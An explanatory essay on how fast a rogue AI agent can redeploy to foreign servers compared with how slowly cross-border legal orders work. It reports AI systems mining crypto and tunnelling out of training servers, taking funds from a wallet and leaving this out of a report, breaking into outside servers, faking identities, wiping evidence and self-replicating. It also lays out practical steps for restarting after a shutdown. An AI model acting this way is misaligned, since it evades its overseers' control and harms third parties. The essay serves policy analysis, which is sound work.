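# The speed gap between automated server redeployment and cross-border legal action

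## The problem, the parties and the argument

A computer program can usually move from one country to another faster than a legal order can follow it. If its server goes offline, the program can restart on a replacement anywhere that someone rents out computers. Courts and police forces have power mainly over companies in their own territory, and they normally need a foreign authority's help to act against a company abroad. Investigators have faced this problem for years with botnets, which are networks of hijacked computers under one controller, and broadcasters have faced it with illegal streaming sites. It now also applies to AI agents, which are programs built around a language model that can plan their own steps, run code and use online services. A rogue agent is an AI-driven program that keeps acting with no person in control of it, or against the wishes of those responsible for it.

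In a hypothetical case, a rogue agent runs on a rented server in the Netherlands and sends out fraudulent invoices. It has put an encrypted copy of its files with a storage service and left a small script on a second, cheap machine. One morning, the hosting company switches the server off on a Dutch prosecutor's order. When the server stops responding, the script rents a new one from a company in Singapore, pays in cryptocurrency and copies the files to it. By lunchtime the invoices are going out again. The prosecutor does not yet know that Singapore is involved, and nobody has begun to draft a request to the second company.

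### Servers, wallets and the people who can act

A host is a company that rents out the servers on which programs run. A customer opens an account with an email address and a means of payment, chooses a machine size and a country, and receives an internet address and a login key. The machine is usually a virtual server, a portion of a larger computer that the host's software creates on demand. Some hosts verify the customer's identity before or after opening the account. Many also take orders through a programming interface, so a program can rent a server without a person using the host's website.

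Agents already do this. Cross (2026), in *AI Agent Blows $6,531 AWS Bill Scanning DN42 Hobby Network*, describes an agent whose operator wanted it to scan a hobbyists' network. In May 2026 it ordered five large servers from Amazon Web Services with no human approval and ran up the bill of the title within 24 hours, for a job that a virtual server at $5 to $10 a month could have handled. The account, and the debt, belonged to the operator. (Amazon later cut the bill to $1,894.)

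An agent with no human sponsor needs its own money, which it can hold in a cryptocurrency wallet. A wallet is essentially a pair of cryptographic keys: anyone can send funds to the address that goes with the public key, and whoever holds the private key can spend them. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (Qu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) stresses that control therefore depends on holding a key, whereas a bank would require a verified person, and that nobody can disable a wallet at the protocol level. It also lists services that sell access to AI models for cryptocurrency, and a smaller number that sell computing. However, an exchange can refuse to convert the money. *Agent Inheritance Protocol* (Hu and Fangting, 2026), a piece of speculative design about agents that outlive their owners, also points out that the issuers of stablecoins (tokens whose value tracks an ordinary currency) can freeze them.

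The host has the most direct power over the agent, since it can stop the machine. It may do so because an order requires it to, or under its contract with the customer (terms-of-service suspension). Several other companies can take away something the agent needs without touching the server. A domain registry, which keeps the master list of names under an ending such as .com, can suspend a name. This hardly affects an agent that opens all its own connections, though it hurts a streaming site with an audience. An access provider, which connects homes and offices to the internet, can stop its subscribers from reaching an address, but this access blocking leaves the server running for everyone else. Payment services can close accounts.

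The supplier of the AI model may matter more than any of these. Many agents don't run their own model. A small server sends each request to the model company's computers, so the company can stop the agent by closing its account, wherever the server is. This remedy doesn't work against an agent that runs a model with downloadable weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) on a machine with its own graphics processors. No model supplier can cut that agent off, although renting such a machine costs far more.

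Police can investigate, ask companies for voluntary help and apply to courts for orders. If a host is abroad and has no presence in the country, a state usually turns to mutual legal assistance (MLA), the formal procedure by which one state asks another to gather evidence or take a measure in a criminal case. In an ordinary case the police would also pursue the person who runs the program. With a rogue agent, that person may have lost control of it or may be dead. Hu and Fangting imagine an agent that has drifted into crime with "no operator to subpoena". In that case, only the companies around the agent can be given an order.

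### Obtaining, preserving, disabling

"A legal request to the host" can mean different things. A production order obliges a company to hand over data, such as the customer's name, payment records, connection logs or a copy of the disk. A preservation order obliges it to keep data it already holds, so that the logs do not expire while the requester prepares the paperwork to obtain them. The program keeps running in both cases. To interrupt it, someone must order the company to disable a service by stopping the server, suspending the domain name or freezing the account.

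The distinction matters because many of the procedures for cross-border requests exist to collect evidence. Faster access to subscriber records does not by itself produce a faster shutdown, and figures on access to records are weak evidence about shutdowns.

It also matters which power investigators use first. If the host shuts the server down immediately, whatever the program held in working memory is lost, perhaps including the login for the next server, so a careful investigator would have the host take a snapshot first. But the agents studied in *Spore in the Wild* (Hu and Rong, 2025) ran inside trusted execution environments, sealed areas of a processor whose contents the machine's owner cannot read. A snapshot or production order would yield little of use there, while an order to shut the server down would work as well as on any other server.

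### The argument in four premises

Two durations matter in the invented case. Redeployment time is the time from losing a server or account to running again on a replacement. Takedown time is the time from a copy's start on a host to its removal, and consists of detection, decision and execution. Legal latency is the part of takedown time spent obtaining and serving a binding order or request. The argument is that the law cannot catch up one order at a time.

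1. Redeployment takes minutes or hours.
2. A binding order against a foreign host takes weeks or more.
3. Each order reaches one host, or a few.
4. Before anyone can seek the next order, someone must find the program's next location.

Therefore, orders sought one at a time cannot keep the agent offline.

As a hypothetical example, if redeployment takes one hour and takedown takes thirty days, the agent is online for 720 of every 721 hours, even if every order succeeds. If the takedown time is halved to fifteen days, the agent is still online for 360 of every 361 hours. Reforms that make requests two or three times faster may be welcome for other reasons, but they barely change the result as long as takedown takes hundreds of times longer than redeployment.

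The conclusion covers only whether orders against foreign hosts, sought one at a time, can keep the agent offline. Such an order can still yield evidence or protect victims for a few hours. The conclusion also assumes that the agent can keep paying for hosting, which the four premises don't state. With each shutdown, the agent may lose an account, a prepaid balance and some working time. If it has little money in reserve, it could run out before the authorities give up, and a series of slow orders would then succeed in keeping it offline.

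Different evidence bears on each premise. For premise 1, it includes records of how fast botnets, streaming sites and AI agents have come back after a shutdown, and identity checks, which can delay a new account. Treaty timelines bear on premise 2, but that premise doesn't apply when a host suspends an account under its terms of service, because the host needs no court to do so. Premise 3 depends partly on how courts draft their orders. In streaming cases, some courts have granted standing orders, which the applicant can extend to new servers, addresses or domain names without a new case. Premise 4 depends on detection, an area where botnet investigations provide experience. Emergency protocols are agreements made before an incident on who may ask for what, on what evidence, and how fast the recipient acts. They would shorten the wait in premise 2 and could speed the search in premise 4 if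 hosts share what they see.

### How close real agents have come

The invented agent acts against the wishes of the people responsible for it, pays its own expenses, rents a server, and starts running again after losing one. Real agents have done some of these things, mostly in separate cases.

The ROME incident belongs under the first. ROME is an agent model that a team affiliated with the Chinese company Alibaba trained by reinforcement learning, a method in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever behavior earned a reward. *Let It Flow* (2025) reports that early one morning Alibaba Cloud's firewall flagged a burst of violations from the training servers. Some of the traffic was probing the internal network, and some looked like cryptomining, the use of processors to earn cryptocurrency. The researchers suspected a misconfiguration or an outside intruder. But the alerts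 recurred irregularly over several training runs, and when the team matched the firewall's timestamps with the training logs, the traffic coincided with episodes in which the model had itself called the tools and run the code. It had diverted graphics processors from training to mining. In one episode it had opened a reverse SSH tunnel to an outside address, a connection started from inside the network that lets an outside computer get past the firewall. The prompts contained no request for any of this. According to Axios' *This AI agent freed itself and started secretly mining crypto*, the researchers then tightened the model's restrictions and changed its training.

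That headline overstates the case. The team's account of the incident does not mention the model controlling a wallet or renting a server. The machines were the developer's own training servers, so the developer could shut everything down without going to any court, domestic or foreign. How the incident came to light is more relevant to the argument above. The first warning came from the cloud's network security rather than from the training data the researchers were watching, and they worked out that the model was the source only after several recurrences.

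Detection took much longer in a case reported by Grigera Naón (2026) in *A rogue OpenAI agent robbed a crypto wallet to obtain funds*. On June 26, 2026, an internal OpenAI model was trying to get a trading app to run on a test version of the Ethereum blockchain, but failed to get free test tokens. It wrote a script that checked 362 wallet addresses whose recovery phrases, the words that unlock a wallet, were public, and it spent tokens from one of them. The tokens were nearly worthless, but the model left the spending out of its final report. Although OpenAI held the logs, it discovered the spending only three months later, on September 25, in an audit of earlier runs. Verma (2026) argues more generally in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them*, published on December 3, that the ability to detect a loss of control has not kept pace with what AI systems can do.

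Other agents have reached further into other people's systems. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke out of an internal cybersecurity test and into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Fortune (2026) reported on tests by the UK's AI Security Institute in which agents running on Anthropic's Mythos model created fake profiles, attacked service providers and wiped the evidence. An agent that can invent a plausible customer weakens any remedy that relies on identity checks. In October, *Rogue AI agent engages 'Skynet mode' to search the internet* (Fadilpašić, 2026) described a malicious agent that hunts for exposed AI models and hijacks them for cryptomining. Because this agent hijacks machines instead of renting them as the invented agent does, an order would have to go to the hijacked machine's owner or that owner's host, and might well shut down an innocent business's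 server.

There are also agents that pay for their own servers, but people launched them for that purpose. Marvin Tong and the Phala Network team opened Spore.fun in December 2024 as an experiment in artificial evolution. Each agent there issues its own cryptocurrency token, promotes it on the social network X, and uses the proceeds to pay for computing on Phala's machines. If the token's total market value reaches $500,000, the agent creates offspring, each with a new wallet, a new token and a randomly altered copy of the parent's settings. An agent that doesn't reach that value within a set period, such as fourteen days, shuts itself down. Hu and Rong counted thirteen offspring over four generations. By May 18, 2025, only the original agent was still running, with $114,072 in its wallet.

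That sum would rent a small server for a very long time, so at least one agent has had the money that the hypothetical case requires. But the money came from speculators during a market boom, and automated traders ruined early launches by buying up new tokens the moment they appeared, until the developers patched the system. The developers also kept a kill switch. X could suspend the accounts the agents relied on for attention, and it requires a verified phone number from accounts that use its developer interface.

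Without a speculative boom the income looks much poorer. Qu and colleagues put the condition for self-funding as

$$\mathbb{E}[R] \geq C_{\text{op}},$$

where $R$ is the agent's revenue over some period and $C_{\text{op}}$ its operating cost over the same period: model use, outside tools, servers, transaction fees and the waste from failed attempts. Masumori, Doi and colleagues (2026), in *OpenLife*, put six agents to roughly this test in the spring of 2026. The agents had a starting balance of $600 and were to earn their keep before it ran out. None did, and from May 9 the researchers paid an allowance of $15 a day. The first income any of the agents earned on its own was $5, from a stranger who bought a book of one agent's essays on day 85. Humans had to open the accounts, since phone verification and CAPTCHAs (puzzles meant to tell people from programs) kept the agents out. Five of the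 six agents ran on commercial models (Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4) and the sixth on a local one, Gemma 4 26B. Stronger models have appeared since, so the result is better evidence about the obstacles than about how long they will last.

None of these cases includes the last step, in which a system comes back elsewhere after someone else shuts it down. Spore.fun's agents multiplied when their tokens did well, not because anyone had taken a server away. Sourbut (2026) similarly says in *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity* that AI systems have already broken into other people's computers and out of their own confinement, but that full escape was still hypothetical in October 2026. The OpenLife agents came closest to planning such a return, with what they called an Escape Pod protocol. Under it, an encrypted copy of an agent may move to a new host only after the group agrees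 that the old one is dead.

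## How long software needs to start again in another country

Redeployment has six steps: noticing that the old server is gone, opening an account with another host, paying, receiving a machine, transferring the program's files to it, and starting the program. An agent can complete some of these steps before it loses its server. If it already has a funded account with a second host, opening one adds no time to redeployment. If a second copy is already running, losing the first causes no interruption.

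Premise 1, that redeployment takes minutes or hours, has to hold for quite different cases. Researchers have timed copying and starting the software. Most of the evidence on opening an account, paying and getting the machine delivered is about whether an agent can do these things at all, with little on how long it needs.

### Before the files can move

A program cannot report its own server's failure, so another machine has to check for it, and the delay depends on how often that machine checks. According to Bau Lab's *OpenClaw AI Agents*, OpenClaw, an open-source framework for building agents, wakes an agent about every 30 minutes even when no message has arrived. A second OpenClaw agent that checked on the first each time it woke would discover a failure after about 15 minutes on average and 30 at worst. A simple monitoring script, like those that alert website owners to outages, can check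 every minute.

*RepliBench*, a set of tests by Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues that the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published in April 2025, includes opening an account with a hosting company. It divides autonomous replication, in which an AI system makes working copies of itself without human help, into 20 families of tasks. In one family, the agent had to sign up for Amazon Web Services, including steps that imitated the email and text-message codes a new customer receives. According to AISI's *RepliBench* announcement, models were good at navigating hosts' websites, choosing machines of the right size and sending cryptocurrency. The tests scored success rather than speed, and because they used simulated versions of outside services where possible, timing them would not have shown how long a real company takes to review a new customer.

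Once an account exists, a virtual server usually starts within minutes of the order, because it runs on a physical computer that is already on. The agent that ran up the Amazon bill could order servers immediately because it used its operator's account and didn't have to sign up or arrange payment. The wait for a server with graphics processors (GPUs) is less predictable, since a host may have none free.

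Paying by card takes seconds, but Qu and colleagues expect self-funding agents to pay in cryptocurrency, which takes anywhere from seconds to about an hour. Bitcoin is at the slow end because the network adds a block of transactions roughly every ten minutes, and a cautious recipient waits for several blocks before treating the money as received.

These minutes probably matter less than the choice of host. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) notes that cryptocurrency has little traction in payments so far. An agent that can pay only in cryptocurrency therefore has fewer companies to rent from. Transfers are also irreversible, so if the new host closes the account and keeps the balance, the agent has no bank to ask for the money back.

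Some developers want to make sign-up much faster for agents in general. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) describes the "cold start" problem, in which an agent tries to use a service for the first time without an account or payment relationship there. A protocol named KYAPay would solve this with a single digital token that combines verified identity claims and payment information, so the agent could register and pay in one exchange. For an agent with a verified identity, two of the six steps would take seconds. A rogue agent would benefit only if it held a token that someone had vouched for, and the issuer could presumably withdraw that token.

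### How much there is to copy

The time needed to copy a model follows from its size and the speed of the connection:

$$t = \frac{8\,P\,b}{r},$$

where $t$ is the time in seconds, $P$ the number of parameters in billions, $b$ the number of bytes that store each parameter, and $r$ the speed in gigabits per second. (The 8 converts bytes to bits.) Two bytes per parameter is a common format. At that precision, a model with 27 billion parameters takes up 54 GB, and copying it at 1 Gbit/s takes 432 seconds, or about 7 minutes. The same formula gives the other times below. They assume that the transfer uses the whole connection without interruption, so real transfers take somewhat longer.

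| What moves | Size | At 1 Gbit/s | At 100 Mbit/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text files of an agent that calls a hosted model | about 50 KB | under a second | under a second |
| 27-billion-parameter model, two bytes each | 54 GB | 7 minutes | 1 hour 12 minutes |
| 122-billion-parameter model, about one byte each | 119 GB | 16 minutes | 2 hours 39 minutes |
| 122-billion-parameter model, two bytes each | 244 GB | 33 minutes | 5 hours 25 minutes |
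| 500-billion-parameter model, two bytes each | 1,000 GB | 2 hours 13 minutes | 22 hours |

The 119 GB row comes from experiments at the research group Palisade Research, reported in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026). Agents copied a 122-billion-parameter model from the Chinese Qwen family. Its files came to about 119 GB, instead of the 244 GB that two bytes per parameter would give. The model ran on two GPUs with 80 GB of memory each, and the larger version would not have fitted into their combined 160 GB. Storing each parameter with fewer bits reduces accuracy somewhat, but it makes a model faster to move and cheaper to host.

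An agent that calls a hosted model doesn't need to copy the model when it moves. A handful of text files distinguishes one OpenClaw agent from another. They contain its instructions, memory and daily logs, and the framework inserts some of them into the model's prompt whenever the agent wakes. *Personality Self-Replicators*, an essay from early 2026, estimates their size at around 50 KB. Even if accumulated history brought the total to 1 MB, a slow home connection could upload it in about a second. In the essay's example, a user tells her agent to make a copy of itself at a cloud company. While she sleeps, the agent creates a server with her login, installs the framework, copies its files over and starts the new instance. For this kind of agent, copying takes too little time to matter, so redeployment time consists of the other five steps.

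To restart elsewhere, an agent also needs another copy of its files, because it loses the copy on a server when the host switches the server off or the police seize it. The hypothetical agent in the Netherlands had left an encrypted backup with a storage service for this reason. If the model's weights are publicly downloadable, the agent would only need to back up its own text files, passwords and keys. In some of the Palisade runs, the agent downloaded the weights from Hugging Face instead of copying them from the machine it was running on, although nobody had suggested this. An agent restored from a backup loses any logs and passwords created since the backup was made.

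### Three copies in 2 hours 41 minutes

Air and colleagues also timed a chain of copies. They supplied four virtual machines, one each in Canada, the United States, Finland and India, each with a GPU with 80 GB of memory. On the Canadian machine they started an agent running Qwen3.6-27B, a model with 27 billion parameters, and gave it a single prompt, after which no human intervened. The agent put a copy of its model, its software and the prompt on the American machine and started it there. That copy did the same in Finland, and the Finnish copy in India. The sequence took 2 hours 41 minutes. The researchers then stopped it, although the last copy was working and could have continued.

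Each copy therefore took 54 minutes on average, in line with the 30 to 60 minutes the researchers give for a single replication. Crossing borders seems to have added no time. If the connections ran at 1 Gbit/s, moving 54 GB took about an eighth of the 54 minutes. The rest was spent gaining access to the machine, installing the software that serves the model, loading the weights and launching the new agent. A paying customer receives access with the login key, so redeploying to a rented server could well be quicker.

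In other respects the experiment was easier than a real return. The machines were already paid for and switched on, and the researchers had told the agent where to find the next one. The 2 hours 41 minutes therefore don't include opening an account, paying or waiting for delivery. The old machine was also still running each time and could supply the files.

The 54-minute figure comes from a single successful chain, and in the wider set of experiments many attempts failed after the files had arrived. Qwen3.6-27B got its weights onto the new machine in 27 runs, but only 16 ended with a copy that answered requests. For the open-weight models, late failures usually happened because transfers timed out or tasks exceeded the amount of text the model can take in at once. If 16 of every 27 attempts succeed and a failed attempt takes as long as a successful one, an agent needs 1.7 attempts on average,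 which raises the expected time from 54 minutes to about an hour and a half.

That failure rate is unlikely to last. Air and colleagues gave the same task to several generations of Anthropic's Claude models, using the 122-billion-parameter Qwen model as the one to be installed. Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025, transferred the files in 32 runs but ended with a working copy in only 6. Claude Opus 4.6, released three months later, ended with a working copy in 29 of 35 runs. Anthropic and other companies have since released stronger models.

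### Adding up the steps

Suppose an agent calls a hosted model, has a funded account with a second host, and is monitored by a script that runs every 30 minutes. On average, the script detects the loss of the server after 15 minutes. The new server is ready a few minutes later, the text files transfer in under a second, and installing the framework takes a few more minutes. The agent is running again in about half an hour, most of which passes before the loss is detected. If the script ran every minute, the agent could be running again in about ten minutes.

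An agent that carries its own 27-billion-parameter model needs longer, about an hour and a quarter. This includes the same quarter of an hour for noticing, a few minutes for the machine and the Palisade average for everything else. Allowing for failed attempts brings the total to nearly two hours, and paying a new host in Bitcoin may add another hour. The agent must also open an account, for which there is no measured figure. That might take minutes if the host's software accepts new customers automatically. If an employee reviews each application, it could take a day or more, longer than all the other steps combined.

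So premise 1 is sound for an agent that has lost only a server, and redeployment could be much slower without undermining the overall argument. With the earlier example's takedown time of thirty days, an agent that took a whole day to come back would still be online for 30 of every 31 days. If it took ten days, it would be online three quarters of the time, and if it took thirty, half the time. A few extra hours at the sign-up page would therefore not weaken the argument, because redeployment would have to take weeks instead of hours to do so.

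### Household devices instead of rented servers

Software can also spread without rented servers. In *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, a study for Anthropic, Zhou and Freeman (2026) examined whether small AI models could copy themselves across smart ovens, off-brand Android TV boxes and similar household devices. They found that a nine-billion-parameter model could get itself running on eight of the nine types of hardware tested. Models of up to 30 billion parameters completed many of the individual replication steps but made mistakes when they had to carry them out in sequence.

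GLM-5.2 and stronger models completed the whole sequence, but in simplified tests. Deccan Chronicle's *AI Models May Soon Self-Replicate Without Access To Data Centers, Anthropic Warns* (2026) notes that the researchers had removed some of the security steps. Zhou and Freeman estimate that small models will reach the same level by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at their past rate, and that small models that can spread with their own weights could follow soon after.

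They expect such a program to spread slowly, with a doubling time of days. Copying accounts for only a small part of that time. At two bytes per parameter, a nine-billion-parameter model takes up 18 GB, which a home connection uploading at 20 Mbit/s sends in two hours. The program presumably spends most of the time finding suitable devices, working on slow processors and recovering from failed attempts.

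Doubling time, however, measures how fast the number of copies grows, not how long one copy takes to restart. A network of thousands of devices that loses one of them has nothing to restart. Slow growth starts to matter when defenders remove many copies at once. If a hypothetical network doubles every three days and a clean-up removes the program from 90 percent of its devices at once, the network needs about ten days to regain its former size, while an agent on a rented server can be back the same afternoon. But a clean-up on that scale is hard to organize, because the network has no central point to shut off and no hosting company has the program as a customer.

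### What takes longer to replace than a server

All the durations so far depend on what the agent has lost. *Personality Self-Replicators* describes how, in 2021, law enforcement agencies from eight countries seized the servers of Emotet, a family of malware that spread mainly through email, and made arrests. Within a year, Emotet was spreading again. The essay cites the case to show how much effort it takes to suppress such software, but the case can equally serve as evidence that enforcement can slow a return, since Emotet took months to come back after losing both servers and people. The equivalent for a rogue agent would be to take away the things it cannot simply rent again.

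If the model supplier closes the agent's account, the agent has to open another, perhaps with a different company, or switch to a model it can run itself. *Personality Self-Replicators* treats this switch as easy in principle because the agent's text files work with any model. At the time, only the most capable models could keep a long-running agent going. The gap between those models and the ones an agent can run itself has probably narrowed, since Qwen3.6-27B succeeded as often as GPT-5.4 in the Palisade tests.

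Switching still changes what the agent has to rent. Air and colleagues price one suitable GPU at $1 to $2 an hour, and the pair that the 122-billion-parameter model needs at $5 to $8. Over a thirty-day month, the single GPU costs $720 to $1,440, compared with $5 to $10 for a small virtual server, although an agent on such a server also pays for its model calls. The agent therefore restarts with a weaker model, a much larger bill, or both.

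The need for GPUs also limits the choice of machines. According to Air and colleagues, only a small fraction of internet-facing servers have suitable GPUs. This matters most for an agent that takes over other people's machines, while one that rents depends on what hosts have available.

Hardware would be a more serious obstacle for a frontier model that had escaped with its own weights. At two bytes per parameter, the weights of the 500-billion-parameter model in the table would fill at least thirteen 80 GB GPUs, and running the model would require more memory. Few customers order that many GPUs at once, and a host is likely to look more closely at one who does.

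A verified identity can also be slow to replace. One task in RepliBench imitated the identity check that banks and some hosts use, which requires a photograph of the customer and a matching identity document. The models failed it completely. But the best of them, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts in 15 of the 20 task families. Black and colleagues concluded that identity checks were among the few things holding replication back, but AISI expected later models to improve substantially at passing them.

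AI models have apparently become better at replicating themselves. BABL AI's *UK Report Warns Frontier AI Capabilities Are Advancing Faster Than Safety Safeguards* summarizes AISI's later results, in which models increasingly succeeded at tasks that include passing identity checks, and overall success on simplified replication tests rose from under 5 percent in 2023 to more than 60 percent by mid-2025. AISI's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* shows that in the third quarter of 2025, models did best at obtaining computing power and money, and were weaker at installing themselves on new machines and keeping access to them. By May 2026, the Palisade agents were also installing themselves on new machines.

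It is less clear how much of this applies to a real sign-up page. AISI reasons that a system that fails an essential component probably cannot replicate, but does not claim that a system that passes every component can. The 2025 scores may also understate the models' ability, because some models recognized the simulation and refused to continue, and others claimed to have finished a task they had never begun. Evidence from outside the laboratory is mixed. The OpenLife agents needed humans to open their accounts, whereas the Mythos agents in AISI's more recent tests created fake profiles themselves.

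An identity check may delay an agent that passes by minutes, but it keeps an agent that fails from restarting through that host at all. Qu and colleagues call the identity-gated account a choke point because an agent with plenty of money can still stop when its host closes the account. How much these checks matter depends on how many hosts require them, which depends partly on the hosts' legal duties to check customers.

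A new identity has no track record, even where no identity documents are required. *The Agent Economy* (2026) proposes markets in which AI agents trade with each other. An agent could create its own identifier when it starts and begin trading at once, but it would build a reputation only by completing transactions, and other participants would use that reputation to decide how far to trust it. An agent that lost its identifier could replace it immediately, but would have to rebuild its reputation from nothing. If it depends on selling services, its income may take far longer to recover than its server.

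Money is the last of these dependencies, and it can be the easiest or the hardest to cut off. A wallet survives the loss of a server as long as its private key exists somewhere else. But a person with access may be able to cut off the funds, as stablecoin issuers can. Qu and colleagues describe several ways to fund an agent and its copies. If they all draw on one wallet that the developer set up, the developer can stop them by withdrawing the funds. If each copy has its own wallet, someone would have to find and freeze the wallets separately. Qu and colleagues expect shared arrangements to come first, because developers profit from them.

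Without a reserve, the agent must again cover its operating costs from revenue, and the available figures suggest little margin. Qu and colleagues cite an agent that published more than 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 in a week. They also cite a model that costs about $1 an hour to run under certain configurations, or $168 a week. The two figures come from different systems, but together they suggest a weekly surplus of about $32, which would have to cover the agent's tools, transaction fees and failed attempts. At the upper price for a single GPU, $336 a week, the agent would run at a loss.

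Freelance work looked no better in the tests that Qu and colleagues review, where even a leading agent completed only 2.5 percent of the projects. Models have improved since then, but each shutdown still adds to costs, because a GPU earns nothing during the hour the agent spends installing itself.

An agent's savings can pay for far more computing time than its income. At these prices, the $114,072 in the last Spore.fun agent's wallet would have paid for a single GPU for six and a half to thirteen years. The $5 that an OpenLife agent earned from its first reader would have paid for two and a half to five hours.

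## How long a legal request across a border takes

Courts can act quickly when the company that has to comply is within their jurisdiction. In a 2026 case, a court took one day to grant Microsoft a temporary restraining order, a short-lived order that a judge can issue before hearing the other side. Premise 2 is therefore only that a binding order against a foreign host takes weeks or more. Officials in the host's country must first turn the request into an order that is binding there, which causes most of the delay.

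Nearly all the published times are for evidence requests, but a request to seize a server would pass through most of the same offices.

### From the investigator to the host and back

*The Mutual Legal Assistance Problem explained* (Kent, 2015) describes how a British police officer obtains data from an American company. The officer first drafts a letter of request with the Crown Prosecution Service, the public prosecutor. The letter then goes to Britain's central authority, which is part of the Home Office. Each country names such an office to send and receive these requests. Officials there check that the letter complies with the treaty between the two countries, and whether it concerns a political offense or conflicts with important public policy.

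Where two countries have no treaty, the investigator has to use letters rogatory, in which one country's court asks another's for help, usually through foreign ministries and embassies. The foreign court has no duty to answer. Rizer and Hobson (2017), in *Cross-Border Data Requests*, put the typical wait at more than a year, if an answer comes at all.

With a treaty, the British letter goes directly to the Office of International Affairs (OIA) at the US Department of Justice (DOJ). OIA's lawyers check it against the treaty again, and against American law. Requests often fail the check against American law at first, and then wait while the requester supplies more information. Obtaining the contents of a customer's files requires a search warrant, so the letter must set out facts that make it probable that the files contain evidence of a crime. The DOJ Office of the Inspector General's *Audit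 of the Criminal Division’s Process for Incoming Mutual Legal Assistance Requests* (2021) reports that, according to staff, even some of their most sophisticated foreign counterparts often had to supply more information at least once.

A foreign request also waits because OIA has too few people. In 2013 each of its attorneys had 264 cases on average, about twice what the office considered manageable, and about 4,500 foreign requests were pending. OIA generally put extraditions and US requests to other countries first, and foreign requests often waited for years. Latvia's prosecutor general held a press conference in 2013 to complain. OIA set up two teams for foreign requests in 2015, and the number of pending cases fell from nearly 6,300 in February 2016 to about 3,800 in May 2018, then generally rose again. From mid-2018 to the end of fiscal year 2020, the office hired 80 people and lost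 79. In April 2021, 27 of the 28 attorneys on the two teams had more than 150 cases each.

OIA usually sent the request to a federal prosecutor in the district where the company is incorporated, often northern California, and the prosecutor rewrote it as an application to a court. Since 2009 OIA has also been able to apply to a court in Washington. Prosecutors, too, tended to put domestic cases first. In 2015 the prosecutors' office in Washington received eight additional positions for foreign requests, but it assigned nobody to work only on those requests. OIA stopped sending that office requests for electronic evidence at the end of 2019 because the office took too long.

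A judge then decides whether to issue the order or warrant. In a budget request for 2015, OIA said its delays arose because many requests fell short of the American legal standard and there weren't enough staff to handle the rest. It did not blame the judges.

After the judge signs a warrant, the FBI serves it on the company. When the company delivers the data, FBI contractors remove everything the warrant doesn't cover, which can be slow if there is a lot of material or it is in a foreign language. The remaining data goes back through both central authorities, which check it again before it reaches the prosecutor and the police officer. Kent adds that some countries' laws require the authorities to send all this by post.

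The FBI's part took 12 to 18 months on average until the bureau received $3.2 million for a unit to handle these requests. From December 2016 to May 2020, it averaged about four months. Much of the earlier delay was evidently waiting time, which a government can reduce without giving up the checks that protect innocent customers. But four months for one stage is still more than a thousand times the two hours that an agent carrying its own model might need to restart.

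### What the published figures measure

The most widely quoted figure, an average of ten months, comes from a panel that advised President Obama on surveillance in 2013. The panel attributed the delay to inefficiency and a lack of resources, an explanation Rizer and Hobson repeat. The European Commission still gives an average of ten months when it presents its own, faster procedure. The figure is now thirteen years old and predates OIA's reorganization and the FBI's new unit.

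Kent cites a United Nations study of cybercrime, also from 2013, in which most countries reported a median response time of 150 days, both for requests they had sent and for those they had received. The panel's average of ten months, or about 300 days, is twice as long, but the two figures are compatible because a few requests that take years can raise an average a great deal while hardly changing the median. The panel was also describing requests to the United States, while the UN surveyed governments worldwide.

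Kent's own figure for British requests, up to 13 months, is a maximum. She thought Britain was probably better placed than most countries because it shares a language with the United States. The route she described is no longer the only one. The CLOUD Act, a 2018 US law, allows the United States to make agreements that let another country's investigators send orders directly to American providers. The United States has such agreements with Britain and Australia, according to ComplexDiscovery's *Seven days out*, an August 2026 article on the new European rules.

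Canada was still negotiating such an agreement when a committee of its parliamentarians (NSICOP) reviewed the problem in 2025. Canadian requests therefore followed nearly the same route as Kent's, from the police through two justice departments to an American prosecutor, a judge and the FBI. NSICOP's *Special Report on the Lawful Access to Communications* gives one Canadian police force's estimate that the process can take three to six months. That is the most recent figure for the whole route, but it has no count of cases behind it. Nobody seems to have published a measurement since the two from 2013.

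Between most European Union countries, investigators use a European Investigation Order, through which a judge or prosecutor in one country has authorities in another gather evidence. By law, the receiving authority has 30 days to decide whether to recognize the order and another 90 to carry it out, or up to 120 days in total, but authorities do not always meet these deadlines. Denmark and Ireland don't take part, so requests to them still need mutual legal assistance. Ireland's absence is a problem because many large technology companies have their European headquarters there.

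The best recent evidence on how these procedures perform comes from the *SIRIUS Electronic Evidence Situation Report 2025* (2026) by Europol and Eurojust, the EU's agencies for police and judicial cooperation. It surveyed judges and prosecutors on their three main problems in 2024. Seventy-three percent named the length of mutual legal assistance with countries outside the EU, and 38 percent named its length within the EU. A quarter said that authorities missed the deadlines for European Investigation Orders. The answers show how common these complaints are, but not how many days a request took.

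The survey also shows that delay can lead to lost evidence. Forty-one percent of respondents had asked a foreign provider for data that no longer existed. That is nearly three quarters of those who had requested data from a foreign provider, since 43 percent had never done so. A rogue agent's traces could disappear too, especially if the host deletes a customer's disk soon after the account closes.

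Even three months is far longer than a restart takes, so the choice among these figures hardly affects the argument. Kent lists search and seizure among the things a country can request under these treaties, so it could ask for a server to be seized. That might well be faster than a request for evidence, because nobody would have to filter the data and send it back before the agent stopped. The request would still have to go through both central authorities and, in most countries, a judge.

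Investigators can avoid much of this delay if a company agrees to help without an order. Europol and Eurojust counted 303,289 requests from EU authorities to a sample of providers in 2024, about three and a half times as many as in 2018, and 76 percent succeeded. Under US law, American companies may voluntarily give foreign police a customer's name and similar records, but not the contents of messages or files unless someone is in danger of death or serious injury. The border therefore delays some kinds of request more than others, but requests for voluntary help are also for data.

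### Direct orders inside the European Union

The EU's e-Evidence Regulation, which was adopted in 2023 and has applied since August 18, 2026, removes most of the intermediate offices. A judge or prosecutor in one member state can send a European Production Order directly to a provider in another, and the provider must hand over the data within ten days, or eight hours in an emergency. A European Preservation Order requires the provider to keep data for 60 days while the investigator prepares a request for it. The investigator can extend this by 30 days.

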